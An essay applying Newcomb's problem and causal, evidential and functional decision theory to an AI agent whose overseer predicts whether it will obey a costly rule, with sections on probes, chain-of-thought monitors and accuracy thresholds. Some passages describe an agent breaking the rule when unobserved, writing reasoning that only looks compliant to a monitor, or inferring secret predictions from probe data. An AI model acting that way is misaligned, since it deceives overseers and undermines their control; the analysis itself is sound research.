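# How AI agents should reason when overseers can predict their choices imperfectly

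## Newcomb's problem, AI overseers and three decision theories

An AI agent is an AI system that plans towards a goal and carries out the steps itself, creating files, acting on the web or passing tasks to other agents, with little or no human oversight. This definition is close to the one in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Because nobody watches each step, whoever runs an agent has good reason to forecast what it will do and to decide beforehand how much access to give it. The agent's overseer is the person, organisation or system that makes such a forecast and acts on it. The overseer acts before the agent chooses, so the agent's choice cannot change the forecast, but it is evidence about the forecast if the overseer has any skill at forecasting. How to choose in that position is an old question in decision theory, the study of rational choice,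 and is known as Newcomb's problem.

### A costly rule

Suppose a company assigns an AI agent to correct the records in a large customer database. During the first half of the job, the agent must write a full justification for every change, which takes time it could spend on more corrections. Before the job starts, an overseer predicts whether the agent will comply with this rule. If the overseer expects compliance, they grant the agent wide permissions for the second half, with access to every server the company owns. Otherwise, they withhold those permissions. The agent knows how the arrangement works but doesn't learn which permissions it has until the second half begins.

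The permissions bring a benefit, b, worth 100 to the agent's goal, equivalent to 100,000 extra records corrected. Breaking the rule brings a saving, s, worth 10, whatever the overseer predicted. The agent cares only about the records, so it places no value on compliance itself. An agent that simply wanted to follow the rule would have different payoffs and face no puzzle. The choice also has no later effects, since nobody reads the justifications, retrains the agent, or sets the terms of its next job based on what it did on this one.

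| | Overseer predicted "comply" | Overseer predicted "break the rule" |
|---|---|---|
| Agent complies | 100 | 0 |
| Agent breaks the rule | 110 | 10 |

The agent gets 10 more in both columns by breaking the rule and skipping the justifications, whether or not it has the permissions. But if the overseer is almost always right, the outcomes worth 0 and 110 are rare. Agents that comply nearly always finish with 100, while those that break the rule nearly always finish with 10.

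### Newcomb's boxes

The physicist William Newcomb posed the original problem in 1960 but never published it, according to *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford, 2010). Benford had written several papers with Newcomb. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard about the problem in 1963 from a friend of Newcomb's and published it in 1969.

A person faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the person would take that box alone. The person knows all of this except the forecast.

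Nozick was interested in a conflict between two principles that most people accept. Under the principle of dominance, a person should take an option that does better than its rival however the world turns out, and taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more. Under the principle of expected utility, a person should weigh each outcome by its probability given the option, and someone who takes one box will very probably find the million. Nozick assumed only that the predictions were highly accurate, not certain. He also ruled out backward causation, so one cannot reply that the choice causes the box to have been filled.

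Nozick found that almost everyone thought the answer was obvious, but that they split about evenly over what it was. Newcomb himself would have taken one box because he saw no sense in fighting a being with godlike powers. When Martin Gardner wrote about the problem in *Scientific American*, he received more mail than for any other column. Neal (2026) notes in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that fifty-seven years of debate have not produced a consensus.

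The database job has the same structure. Complying corresponds to taking one box, and breaking the rule to taking two. The wide permissions correspond to the million, and the saving of 10 to the visible $1,000. Neal also states some conditions that writers on the problem often leave out. The predictor must fix the contents of the boxes before the person starts to deliberate, and the person must care only about the money from this one episode, not about later predictions. The database example assumes both conditions.

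This case differs from Newcomb's in two ways. First, the permissions are worth only ten times the saving, whereas Newcomb's million is a thousand times the sum in the transparent box. The smaller this ratio is, the more accurate the predictor has to be before its accuracy gives the agent any reason to comply. Second, a company overseeing agents has an ordinary reason to give more access to those it expects to follow its rules, whereas Newcomb's predictor gives away a fortune for no stated reason.

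Both cases are Newcomb-like problems, in which a choice is evidence about something that affects the payoff but that the choice does not cause. For humans, these have mostly been thought experiments. Neal quotes the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who wrote that no real person has faced, or ever will face, a version with a 90% accurate predictor. Neal disagrees, and thinks present-day statistics could produce a predictor good enough to raise the question. Either way, the doubt carries less weight for software. People rarely meet an exact copy of themselves or a near-perfect predictor of their behaviour, but others can duplicate or inspect an AI system's code and internal parameters, as MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) point out in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*.

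### Three theories of how to choose

Causal, evidential and functional decision theory all tell an agent to pick the option with the highest expected value, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. In most of life they give the same advice. For example, studying both helps a student pass an exam and indicates that the student is more likely to pass, so all three theories recommend it. When an act indicates something that it does not cause, the theories disagree about which probabilities to use and so can give different advice. Suppose the overseer is right 99% of the time, both about agents that comply and about agents that break the rule.

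**Causal decision theory (CDT)** says that one should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. It evaluates each act as if the agent's choice had been fixed from outside. Sjölander's *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) does this formally by replacing the equation that normally produces the choice with a constant and leaving unchanged everything that is not causally downstream. In symbols, CDT picks the act a with the highest E(U | do(A = a)), where U is the payoff, A the agent's act, E the expected value, and "do" marks a choice fixed from outside. The overseer's prediction came before the choice, so it stays the same whichever act is chosen. If p is the agent's probability that the overseer has granted the permissions, complying is worth 100p and breaking the rule is worth 100p + 10, which is 10 more for every value of p. The overseer's accuracy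 may affect p, but it doesn't affect this difference. That is true even if the prediction is certain to be right, on the view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* takes from Howard Sobel. So a CDT agent facing an almost perfect overseer breaks the rule, and in Newcomb's problem it takes both boxes. If it knows that it will choose this way, it expects to find the permissions withheld and the opaque box empty.

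**Evidential decision theory (EDT)** says to choose the act that, taken as evidence, gives the highest expected value. The agent asks whether learning that it had complied would be better news than learning that it had broken the rule. The formula drops the "do" and becomes E(U | A = a), the expected payoff given that the act is a. With the 99% overseer, complying is worth 0.99 × 100 = 99, and breaking the rule is worth 0.01 × 110 + 0.99 × 10 = 11. EDT therefore recommends complying, and in Newcomb's problem it recommends taking one box, by $990,000 to $11,000. Accepting this doesn't require believing that complying causes the permissions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who published the distinction between the two theories in 1978, as saying that EDT ranks acts by their auspiciousness and CDT ranks them by their efficacy. Standard EDT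 recommends complying, but Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey each developed a refinement that can lead an evidential reasoner to take both boxes.

**Functional decision theory (FDT)**, much newer than the other two, is the view that one should choose as if setting the output of one's decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or modelled. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) compares the agent and its predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither influences the other, but it makes no sense to imagine them giving different sums, because both carry out the same addition. An overseer who predicts by modelling the agent's reasoning is, in effect, running the agent's decision procedure in advance. The agent should therefore ask which output would be best, given that the overseer's model will produce the same output with 99% reliability. This again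 gives 99 for complying and 11 for breaking the rule, so FDT recommends complying, and taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

FDT's arithmetic matches EDT's, but the reasoning is different, and in other cases the difference changes the advice. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a world where smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer. Choosing to smoke is evidence of having the lesion, so standard EDT advises against it. FDT, like CDT, recommends smoking, because the lesion does not model anyone's reasoning. For an AI agent, this means that FDT's advice depends on how the overseer predicts as well as on how often the overseer is right.

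MacDermott and colleagues express FDT by restoring the "do" and applying it to the agent's policy, meaning its rule or set of probabilities for choosing. An FDT agent imagines fixing this policy, whereas a CDT agent imagines fixing a single act. The researchers pair this with a logical notion of cause, under which two systems that run the same code share one policy, so fixing it for one fixes it for both.

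### What there is to predict in a language model

How language models work determines what an overseer can know about the AI agents discussed here, which run on them. A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple processing units arranged in layers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines a weight as the strength of a connection between two units. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model performs well. After that, they normally stay fixed while the model is in use. The weights are stored as a very large file of numbers, and anyone who has the file can copy it and run it.

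Activations are the numbers a model's units produce as it processes a particular input. Unlike the weights, they change with each request. They are the nearest thing a model has to a momentary state of mind, and whoever runs the model can record them because the computation happens on ordinary hardware.

Many current models also write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they reply or act. The agent in the database job might write several paragraphs about whether the justifications are worth the time before it makes its first correction. An overseer could also read this text, although it may not reveal what determined the choice.

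Chance also affects what a language model does. The model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software around it usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The drawn token joins the input for the next step, so a small early difference can grow into a different decision. Operators can switch the randomness off by always taking the most probable token, but they often leave it on. Bengio and colleagues list inconsistent outputs for identical inputs among the limitations of current systems.

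Randomness in an agent's choices limits how accurately an overseer can predict them. Suppose an agent complies in nine out of ten runs of exactly the same job. An overseer who knew the agent's policy perfectly, and so always predicted compliance, would still be wrong in about one run in ten. The overseer could do better only by knowing in advance how the random draws would fall.

An overseer can forecast an agent's choice in three main ways. The most direct is to read the agent's internal states with a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a property from activations. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) used a probe to predict, before a model had written any reasoning, whether it would call an external tool. The overseer can also test the agent's behaviour or look up its record on earlier jobs, and expect it to act the same way on this one. Or the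 overseer can run a copy of the agent, with the same weights and the same or a similar input, and watch what the copy does before the real job starts.

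## When a prediction about an AI creates a Newcomb-like problem

An overseer can predict an AI agent's choice very accurately without creating a Newcomb-like problem. Small changes to the database job turn it into a case of ordinary monitoring, where CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend complying. With other changes, the agent's choice gives it no evidence about the prediction.

Neal lists thirteen conditions for a genuine Newcomb's problem. Some only pin down the original story, with its examination room and its dollars. Adapted to an overseer and an AI agent, the ones that matter here come to five:

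1. The overseer makes the prediction and acts on it before the agent starts to deliberate.
2. The agent's payoff depends on the prediction.
3. The agent's choice does not cause the prediction.
4. The agent does not know the prediction when it chooses.
5. The choice remains evidence about the prediction, given everything else the agent knows.

Neal stipulates that the participants are human and leaves open whether the right choice is the same for an AI as for a person. But none of these five conditions depends on what the agent is made of.

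The first condition mentions deliberation because the agent's thinking could otherwise influence the prediction. The agent would then have a causal reason to think in whatever way produces a favourable prediction. Neal rejects a proposal to use brain recordings to read people's decisions 350 to 400 milliseconds before they become aware of their decisions, because that leaves no time to reconsider.

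The fifth condition needs a more exact statement. Let B stand for everything the agent knows when it chooses. Complying is evidence of a favourable prediction if

P(predicted "comply" | agent complies, B) > P(predicted "comply" | agent breaks the rule, B).

Neal sets a stronger condition, that the probability of a correct prediction must equal the overseer's known accuracy, whichever option the agent takes and whatever else B contains. An agent that meets it can put the known accuracy straight into EDT's formula, which gave the earlier values of 99 for complying and 11 for breaking the rule. An agent that meets only the weaker condition must first work out its own probabilities. An agent that knows the prediction meets neither condition, because it assigns the same probability, 1 or 0, on both sides of the inequality.

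### Why the fifth condition is the hardest to meet

An outsider can measure an overseer's accuracy by counting correct predictions across many agents. The fifth condition is about what one agent should believe about its own case, and agents know things about themselves that the count doesn't include.

Neal illustrates this with a game-show story by Viger, Hefer and Viger. An oracle who is right 99% of the time asks a contestant only one question, whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, so she can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty. She therefore does not face Newcomb's problem, despite the oracle's accuracy. An AI agent would be in the same position if its overseer granted permissions based on model version and the agent knew both its version and the overseer's rule.

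Neal shows that, in general, the evidence disappears if participants know which categories the predictor uses, which one they belong to, and how often the predictor forecasts each choice for that category. If they don't know their own category or anything else relevant about themselves, the predictor's accuracy applies to them in full. Participants would probably know their category if it were based on age or height, but may well not if it were based on brain volume or a gene variant. A probe's reading is like the gene variant in this respect, because an agent does not ordinarily see its own activations.

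Many cases fall in between. Neal works through examples with two categories of people and a predictor who is right 70% of the time. If the categories are equally common, a participant who knows their category but has no idea how people in either category tend to choose should still think the predictor is 70% likely to be right about them. If their category covers only 20% of people, the figure drops to 63%. Firmer opinions about how each category behaves can weaken the link between choice and prediction much more. In one example, the participant should put the chance that the opaque box is full at 77% after taking one box and 71% after taking two, so their choice is hardly evidence of what the box contains, even though the predictor is still right 70% of the time overall.

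Neal thinks the biggest threat to the condition is private knowledge, including knowledge of how one's deliberation is going. Someone who thinks of a clever and unusual argument for taking both boxes may doubt that the predictor anticipated it. This doubt is harder to maintain when the predictor is very accurate, because people can more easily believe they are an exception if predictions fail 10% of the time than if they fail 0.01% of the time.

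AI agents probably have less private knowledge than people do. Beyond what training put into its weights, an agent starts a job with little more than the text it is given, which the overseer can also read. But the overseer cannot use the agent's later reasoning to make the prediction, because the agent has not written it yet.

Randomness creates a problem that matters more for language models than for people. Suppose half of a company's agents comply in 80% of jobs and the other half in 20%, with a random draw deciding each job. The overseer can tell the two kinds apart perfectly and predicts "comply" for the first kind and "break the rule" for the second. These predictions will be correct for 80% of compliant choices and 80% of rule-breaking ones. Neal uses the same numbers for people who randomize. But an agent that knows it is mostly compliant can deduce that the overseer predicted compliance,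 so even if its draw comes out as "break the rule", this is no evidence that the permissions are missing. If an agent knows its own policy well enough, its choice can give it no evidence about the prediction, even when it doesn't know in advance what it will choose.

### Monitoring, reputation and visible predictions

The table compares four versions of the database job to show where ordinary incentives end and a Newcomb-like problem begins. It assumes that any prediction the overseer makes is right 99% of the time.

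| Arrangement | Link between choice and permissions | CDT recommends | EDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| The overseer checks the logs, then decides on permissions | The choice causes the decision | Comply | Comply |
| The overseer predicts in secret, and this job affects later ones | Evidence on this job, cause on later ones | Comply if the later loss exceeds 10 | Comply |
| The overseer predicts and shows the agent the result | None | Break the rule | Break the rule |
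| The overseer predicts in secret, and the job is a single one | Evidence only | Break the rule | Comply |

An overseer who waits until halfway through the job and reads the logs doesn't need to predict anything. The agent gets the permissions by writing the justifications, so complying brings 100 and breaking the rule brings 10. Occasional checks can be enough, as with ticket inspections and tax audits. If the overseer looks with probability q and otherwise grants the permissions without looking, breaking the rule brings 110 − 100q on average, so complying is better once q exceeds 10%.

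A monitor that reads the agent's chain of thought while the agent is still deciding is also one of these causal cases. Like a predictor, the monitor acts before the final choice, but the agent's reasoning helps cause the monitor's verdict. The agent therefore has an ordinary reason to write reasoning that looks compliant.

Reputation mixes the two kinds of link. Suppose the overseer predicts in secret but also uses the agent's conduct on this job to set the terms of the next. The agent's conduct can't change the prediction for this job, but it can change the next one. If breaking the rule would lose the agent later permissions worth more than 10, CDT recommends complying. If the developer retrains the model on the logs, the agent's choice also affects the weights, which gives the agent a causal reason to consider that effect if it cares what later versions of the model do. An agent that can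 settle its policy before the overseer makes the prediction has a causal reason to consider the prediction, because its policy helps to cause it. In all these cases, an agent might comply for reasons unrelated to Newcomb's problem, so its behaviour would not reveal which decision theory it follows.

If the agent can see the prediction, its choice no longer gives it evidence about what was predicted. Breaking the rule gets it 110 rather than 100 if it has the permissions, and 10 rather than nothing if it doesn't. MacDermott and colleagues analyse the equivalent case with two transparent boxes and find that EDT, like CDT, takes both. FDT still takes one, because it evaluates a whole policy without first taking account of what the agent has seen. Showing the prediction can also make it impossible for the overseer to predict correctly. Neal notes that no predictor can be right about someone who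 takes one box on seeing that the other is empty and both on seeing that it is full.

In practice, an agent might learn the prediction by accident if it tried to open one of the restricted servers during the first half of the job and found out whether it had access. To keep the prediction secret, an overseer would have to block access for everyone until the second half began.

CDT and EDT clearly diverge only when the prediction is secret and concerns a single job, and even then only if the agent's choice is still evidence of the prediction. Some philosophers have argued that a rational agent's choice never would be.

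### The tickle defence

In the secret, single job, EDT recommends complying only because complying is good news about the permissions. The tickle defence is the argument that a self-aware agent already has this news, good or bad, before it acts. In *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*, Cavalcanti (2009) traces the defence to Terence Horgan, who proposed it in 1981 for a medical example about smoking. The "tickle" is the craving a person feels before deciding whether to smoke.

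Applied to the database job, it starts from the overseer's success. An overseer who predicts well must be responding to something that is already present in the agent and that later leads to its choice. Suppose this is an inclination that comes from what the agent believes and wants. The agent can notice the inclination before it acts. Once it has done so, the act tells it nothing more about what the overseer found. If T stands for the inclination,

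P(predicted "comply" | agent complies, T) = P(predicted "comply" | agent breaks the rule, T).

The inclination screens off the act from the prediction, so an agent that knows its inclination learns nothing more about the prediction from its act. Suppose 95% of agents inclined to comply receive the permissions, but only 5% of agents inclined to break the rule do. An agent that knows it is inclined to comply expects 95 from complying and 105 from breaking the rule. An agent that knows it is inclined to break the rule expects 5 and 15. Breaking the rule is better by 10 in both cases, so EDT, like CDT, recommends it.

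By this reasoning, an agent inclined to comply concludes that it should break the rule, which suggests that its thinking was not heading toward compliance. Ellery Eells's version replaces the passing inclination with a more stable "metatickle", which Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, describes as a fact about the agent's own beliefs and desires. Eells assumed that whatever the predictor detects can make a rational agent act only by giving it beliefs and desires that make the act look best. An agent that knows its beliefs and desires therefore already knows everything its act could reveal. In a passage quoted in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, Eells describes the requirement as suitably monitoring one's own deliberation. Richard Jeffrey, who had a similar idea, held that the relevant beliefs and desires are those the agent has at the end of deliberation.

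Huttegger finds that Eells and Jeffrey both treat deliberation too casually. Brian Skyrms described how it should proceed. An agent that thinks it will probably comply takes this as evidence that it has the permissions. It then recalculates what each option is worth, revises its estimate of what it will do, and repeats the process. As the agent absorbs the evidence, the remaining link between act and prediction should shrink. But Skyrms showed that, even under Eells and Jeffrey's assumptions, this process does not reliably make EDT and CDT agree. Huttegger drops one assumption that all three shared and constructs models in which the theories agree more widely. They still conflict when an agent expects not to be fully effective as an agent.

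Another difficulty is that an agent may not do what it chose. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* distinguishes choosing an act from carrying it out. An agent's beliefs and desires might screen off its choice without screening off what it does. For example, a language model could decide in its reasoning to comply and then skip a justification because of an unlucky random draw. That slip is evidence about the overseer's prediction if the overseer measured a general tendency to slip, but not if the draw is unrelated to what the overseer measured.

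Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, has used the tickle defence to sort genuine Newcomb problems from apparent ones. He applied it to an experiment published in 1992 by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky. They told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers, and 65% took one box. According to Neal, Ahmed suspects that these people thought the program had detected their initial inclinations. If so, they should have taken both boxes even by EDT's standards, because they knew their own inclinations, and the experiment did not pose a real Newcomb problem. Neal accepts the inference but sees little reason to think that the participants believed this about the program.

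Ahmed also described a case where the defence fails. Two people may share both their desires and their way of deliberating. Each can know what they wanted at the start and which way they are leaning halfway through, but not where their reasoning will end. They can learn that only by deciding, and until then each must treat their own decision as evidence about the other's.

Neal bases a general reply on this point. In Newcomb's problem, everyone wants money and knows the same facts about the setup. If some people take one box and others take two, they must differ in their decision rules or in how well they apply them. A predictor who succeeds in such a population is responding to something connected with how people reason, so participants can't learn the prediction by inspecting their own desires.

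Eells had dismissed this possibility because he thought no common cause could affect which decision rule a rational person uses. Neal replies that this assumes everyone has settled the dispute between the theories correctly, though thoughtful people have disagreed about it for decades. Perfectly rational participants would also all make the same choice, so predicting it would be trivial. Ahmed also rejects an effect on decision rules in the smoking example, which is odd because he accepts a shared mechanism of deliberation elsewhere.

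Neal's reply looks stronger for AI agents than for people. The agents in the database job all care only about corrected records, and they have all read the same description of the arrangement. Two models with different training could still reason differently about it, one causally and the other evidentially. Neither would feel anything like a craving beforehand, but an overseer might detect the difference.

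Even where there is an inclination to notice, the agent has to notice it very accurately. Suppose half the agents have a disposition to comply and half to break the rule. Agents act in line with their disposition 95% of the time, and the overseer reads it correctly 95% of the time, which makes the overseer right about the final choice in roughly 90% of cases. Each agent also gets its own reading of its disposition before it acts, and all these errors are independent. For an agent whose self-reading points to "comply", EDT gives these values:

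| Accuracy of the agent's self-reading | Complying | Breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no self-knowledge) | 90.5 | 19.5 |
| 80% | 93.8 | 30.7 |
| 99% | 95.0 | 90.5 |
| 99.9% | 95.0 | 103.3 |

According to evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent that can read its own disposition with 99% accuracy should still comply, because acting against its self-reading would be evidence that the self-reading was wrong. The tickle defence changes this recommendation only when self-knowledge is almost perfect, at least where the permissions are worth ten times the saving. Whether any model knows itself that well is an empirical question.

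### An AI that can read its own code

Cavalcanti accepts that programs could face Newcomb problems, since running a copy of a program is enough to predict it, and thinks that a company would do better to build them with the evidential theory. But Cavalcanti also suggests that an AI with access to all the relevant parts of its own algorithm might escape these problems, because it could know in advance what a predictor would have expected of it. It would then learn nothing new from its choice, so it could not be in a Newcomb problem. Cavalcanti calls this the essence of the tickle defence, and adds that it solves the problem only by dismissing it.

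The weak point is the assumption that an agent that has its own algorithm also knows what it will do. Suppose the agent has a file containing its own weights and a complete description of the job. To learn whether it will comply, it has to run the same computation it performs when it deliberates. It could start a copy of itself to find out sooner, but a copy with exactly the same input would start another copy, and so on without end. A copy with a simpler input would show what the agent does in a different situation. MacDermott and colleagues include this limit in their version of a dilemma between two agents with identical source code. Each agent knows that the code produces the same policy in both, but it can learn what that policy does only by deciding.

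An overseer does not face the same obstacle. They are outside the computation, can spend more time on it, and may be able to rely on a shortcut, such as a probe that is right most of the time.

Cavalcanti's conclusion does hold for an agent with a different kind of access. If the overseer used a probe, an agent that can obtain both the probe and the activations it was applied to can quickly compute the result, which puts it in the same position as an agent that has seen the prediction. An agent with the overseer's records of its past conduct might also be able to infer the prediction. It could learn that it complies in 80% of such jobs, for example, without knowing what it will do this time. So the overseer can let an agent read its own code without removing the Newcomb problem, but must withhold the measurements used to make the prediction.

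### Bermúdez's challenge

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez doubts that anyone has yet described a real Newcomb problem. *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, Gallow's review of a collection of essays, illustrates his position with everyday examples. Someone who votes gains evidence that like-minded people are voting too, though one vote will almost certainly not change the result. A Calvinist who resists temptation gains evidence of being among the saved, though God settled that long ago. Bermúdez accepts that people make such choices but reserves the name "Newcomb problem" for cases where EDT and CDT disagree. In realistic cases, he thinks, people can gather all the readily available information about the prediction before they decide. Their choice then gives them no further evidence about it, so the two theories agree. Gallow notes that Eells had used much the same reasoning to defend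 EDT, not to deny that Newcomb problems exist.

Jeffrey eventually developed a similar doubt. In *Realizing Newcomb's Problem*, Slezak (2013) recalls that Jeffrey compared Newcomb problems to Escher's drawing of a staircase whose parts all look sound but which no one could build.

Bermúdez therefore asked, in a challenge Neal quotes, for one fully described decision problem that meets the conditions, with a convincing account of how a rational person could come to have the probabilities it requires. Neal describes a predictor who sorts people into categories by their background and crude brain measurements. To learn how each category chooses, the predictor must first use faked evidence of past accuracy to persuade a large sample of people that the problem they face is real. The predictor then adjusts the accuracy it announces until it matches what the data allow. Neal admits that practical,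 ethical and financial obstacles make anyone unlikely to do this, but argues that nothing in it is fantastic.

AI oversight makes the same procedure far easier. A company can run an agent on the database job thousands of times from the same starting state and record what a probe showed and what the agent then did. It can then tell the next agent the probe's measured hit rates but withhold that agent's own reading. This meets Bermúdez's requirements, because the mechanism of prediction is explicit and the agent has good grounds for its probabilities, provided it believes what the company tells it and does not suspect that this run is another test. The agent cannot find out its own reading before it chooses, because the company controls what it can see.

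A company could meet this challenge by building such a case with ordinary tools, but that doesn't make them common. An overseer who predicts an agent's conduct would normally also keep the logs and use them to decide what the agent may do next time. The agent then has an ordinary causal reason to comply, in addition to whatever evidence its choice provides about the prediction.

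## How accurate a prediction must be to matter

EDT recommends complying only if the agent's choice is strong enough evidence about a secret prediction to justify giving up what the agent would save by not complying. How strong the evidence must be depends on the payoffs. In Newcomb's original problem, even very weak evidence is enough.

### Deriving the threshold

Two hit rates describe the overseer's accuracy. Let t be the share of compliant choices that the overseer predicted as compliant, and u the share of rule-breaking choices that the overseer predicted as rule-breaking. An agent that complies gets the benefit b with probability t. An agent that breaks the rule gets the saving s for certain, and also gets b if the overseer wrongly predicted compliance, which has probability 1 − u. EDT therefore gives these values:

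- Complying: tb
- Breaking the rule: (1 − u)b + s

Complying is better when tb > (1 − u)b + s. Dividing by b and rearranging gives

t + u − 1 > s/b.

The left side measures how informative the prediction is. It is a compliant agent's chance of having the permissions, t, minus a rule-breaker's chance, 1 − u. It is 0 if both are equally likely to have them and 1 if the overseer is always right. The right side is the saving divided by the benefit. In the database job this is 0.1, so EDT recommends complying if a compliant agent's chance of having the permissions is more than ten percentage points higher than a rule-breaker's.

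If both hit rates equal R, the condition becomes R > (1 + s/b)/2.

| Case | s/b | R must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's boxes ($1,000 and $1,000,000) | 0.001 | 50.05% |
| The database job (10 and 100) | 0.1 | 55% |
| A saving worth half the benefit | 0.5 | 75% |

If the saving is at least as large as the benefit, no overseer is accurate enough. *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems* (Di Lavore, Jacobs and Román, 2024) analyzes a case with the same ratio as the database job, in which the boxes hold $1 and $10 and the predictor is right 80% of the time. Taking only the $10 box yields $8 on average, and taking both yields $3. With a perfect predictor the figures would be $10 and $1, so the lower accuracy cuts the advantage of taking one box from $9 to $5. That advantage would disappear at 55% accuracy.

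The philosopher David Lewis published the general rule in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979). The two hit rates can differ, as long as their average exceeds (1 + s/b)/2. This is the same condition in another form, and Lewis remarked that it was not a very high standard. For example, an overseer who recognizes 99% of compliant agents but only 15% of rule-breakers has an informativeness of 0.14, which is enough for the database job. Complying is then worth 99 and breaking the rule 95.

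CDT has no such threshold, because breaking the rule is better by s whatever the overseer predicted. Lewis accepted this reasoning and would have taken the thousand dollars no matter how reliable the predictor was.

Under EDT, complying is better by b(t + u − 1) − s. The two theories' sums therefore differ only by the benefit multiplied by the informativeness, b(t + u − 1). This term is 98 with the 99% overseer and 0 with an overseer who tosses a coin. Below the threshold, it is too small to outweigh the saving, so breaking the rule is better under both theories.

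### Nozick's 60% predictor

Many people find a threshold of 50.05% absurdly low. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time, and he thought it crucial that the predictor be almost certain to be right. Under EDT, however, taking one box is clearly better even at 60% accuracy, with an expected payoff of $600,000 compared with $401,000 for taking both.

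An extra dollar is worth less to people the more money they have. This raises the accuracy threshold, but by far too little to change EDT's recommendation when the predictor is 60% accurate. Such a predictor has an informativeness of 0.2, so EDT would recommend taking both boxes only if $1,000 were worth more than a fifth as much as $1,000,000. The threshold in the database job isn't affected, because the agent values every corrected record equally.

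Neal thinks Nozick was mistaken about how people would choose, and that many would still take one box at 60%. Nozick later reported some evidence for this in his account of the first 148 letters from *Scientific American* readers who had tried to resolve the paradox, which Gardner printed in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. Of the letter writers, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both. Many of the one-boxers had done the calculation and said they would take one box at any accuracy from 0.5005 up. The letters don't show what most people would do, because the writers liked the puzzle enough to write in and had no money at stake. But they are hard to reconcile with Nozick's claim about "each of us".

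Someone who takes one box when the predictor is 99% accurate and both boxes when it is 60% accurate is following neither EDT nor CDT, unless they value the thousand dollars very highly. Under EDT, they would switch at about 50%, and under CDT, they would always take both boxes. Similarly, Neal points out that Ahmed and Price defend one-boxing for its better average return and assume a predictor that is right 95% of the time, but their argument applies equally at 51%.

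### Why overall accuracy misleads

People usually quote a predictor's accuracy as the share of all its predictions that were right. This figure mixes the two hit rates in proportions that depend on how the agents behave. If agents comply in a share c of jobs, then

overall accuracy = ct + (1 − c)u.

Suppose agents comply in 95% of jobs. An overseer who always predicts "comply" is right 95% of the time, but t is 1 and u is 0, so the informativeness is zero. Every agent gets the permissions whatever it does. Under EDT, complying is worth 100 and breaking the rule is worth 110, so EDT recommends breaking the rule.

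One of Neal's examples shows how far the two measures can come apart. Four-fifths of the people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and the rest belong to a category in which 55% do. Overall, only 15% take one box. Three ways of predicting their choices compare as follows:

| Method | Overall accuracy | One-boxers predicted correctly | Two-boxers predicted correctly | Informativeness |
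|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict two boxes | 85% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Predict the more common choice in each category | 87% | 73% | 89% | 0.63 |
| Use categories, but randomize to make the hit rates equal | 77% | 77% | 77% | 0.54 |

Using the categories improves overall accuracy by only two percentage points, but it raises informativeness from zero to 0.63. The method with the lowest overall accuracy would still give an EDT agent ample reason to take one box.

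*Newcomb's many problems* (Levi 1978, first published in 1975) is the source of this distinction between overall and conditional accuracy. According to Neal, Levi took a "highly accurate" predictor to mean one that is nearly always right overall. If far more people choose one way than the other, overall accuracy doesn't determine the two hit rates, so Levi concluded that the problem has no determinate solution. Neal replies that the story is more naturally read as stating the hit rates, since these measure the predictor's skill whatever people tend to choose. That seems right for Newcomb's story, where the author can stipulate what "accurate" means. But a published figure for a real predictor could be of either kind, and an agent can't use overall accuracy without also knowing how often agents comply.

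The overseer may also care what share of the agents predicted to break the rule would actually have broken it. This share can be low even when the prediction is very informative. If 95% of agents comply and both hit rates are 90%, rule-breakers make up only about a third of the agents that the overseer refuses. The overseer might well find this unacceptable, even though the informativeness is 0.8, eight times what EDT requires in the database job.

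### Turning an AUROC into hit rates

Most studies of probes report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) rather than hit rates or overall accuracy. A probe gives each run a score. If a higher score means the agent is more likely to comply, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen compliant run scores higher than a randomly chosen rule-breaking run, with ties counting as half. The AUROC is 0.5 for a useless probe and 1 for a perfect one.

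An AUROC doesn't depend on how common compliance is, so a probe that gives every run the same score gets 0.5, even if 95% of agents comply. But it measures how well the probe ranks pairs of runs, so it isn't a hit rate. An overseer sees one run at a time and must pick a cutoff score to decide whether to grant or withhold permissions. Each cutoff gives a different t and u. The ROC curve plots t against 1 − u for every possible cutoff, so its height above the diagonal at each cutoff is the informativeness there.

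Converting an AUROC into hit rates requires an assumption about how the scores are distributed. A common one is the equal-variance normal model, in which the scores of compliant and rule-breaking runs each follow a bell curve of the same width. If the centres of the curves are d standard deviations apart, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2).

A cutoff halfway between the centres makes both hit rates, t and u, equal to Φ(d/2). It also maximizes their average, which is the balanced accuracy.

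| AUROC | Balanced accuracy at the best cutoff | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | 55% | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | 64% | 0.29 |
| 0.83 | 75% | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 82% | 0.64 |
| 0.95 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 0.90 |

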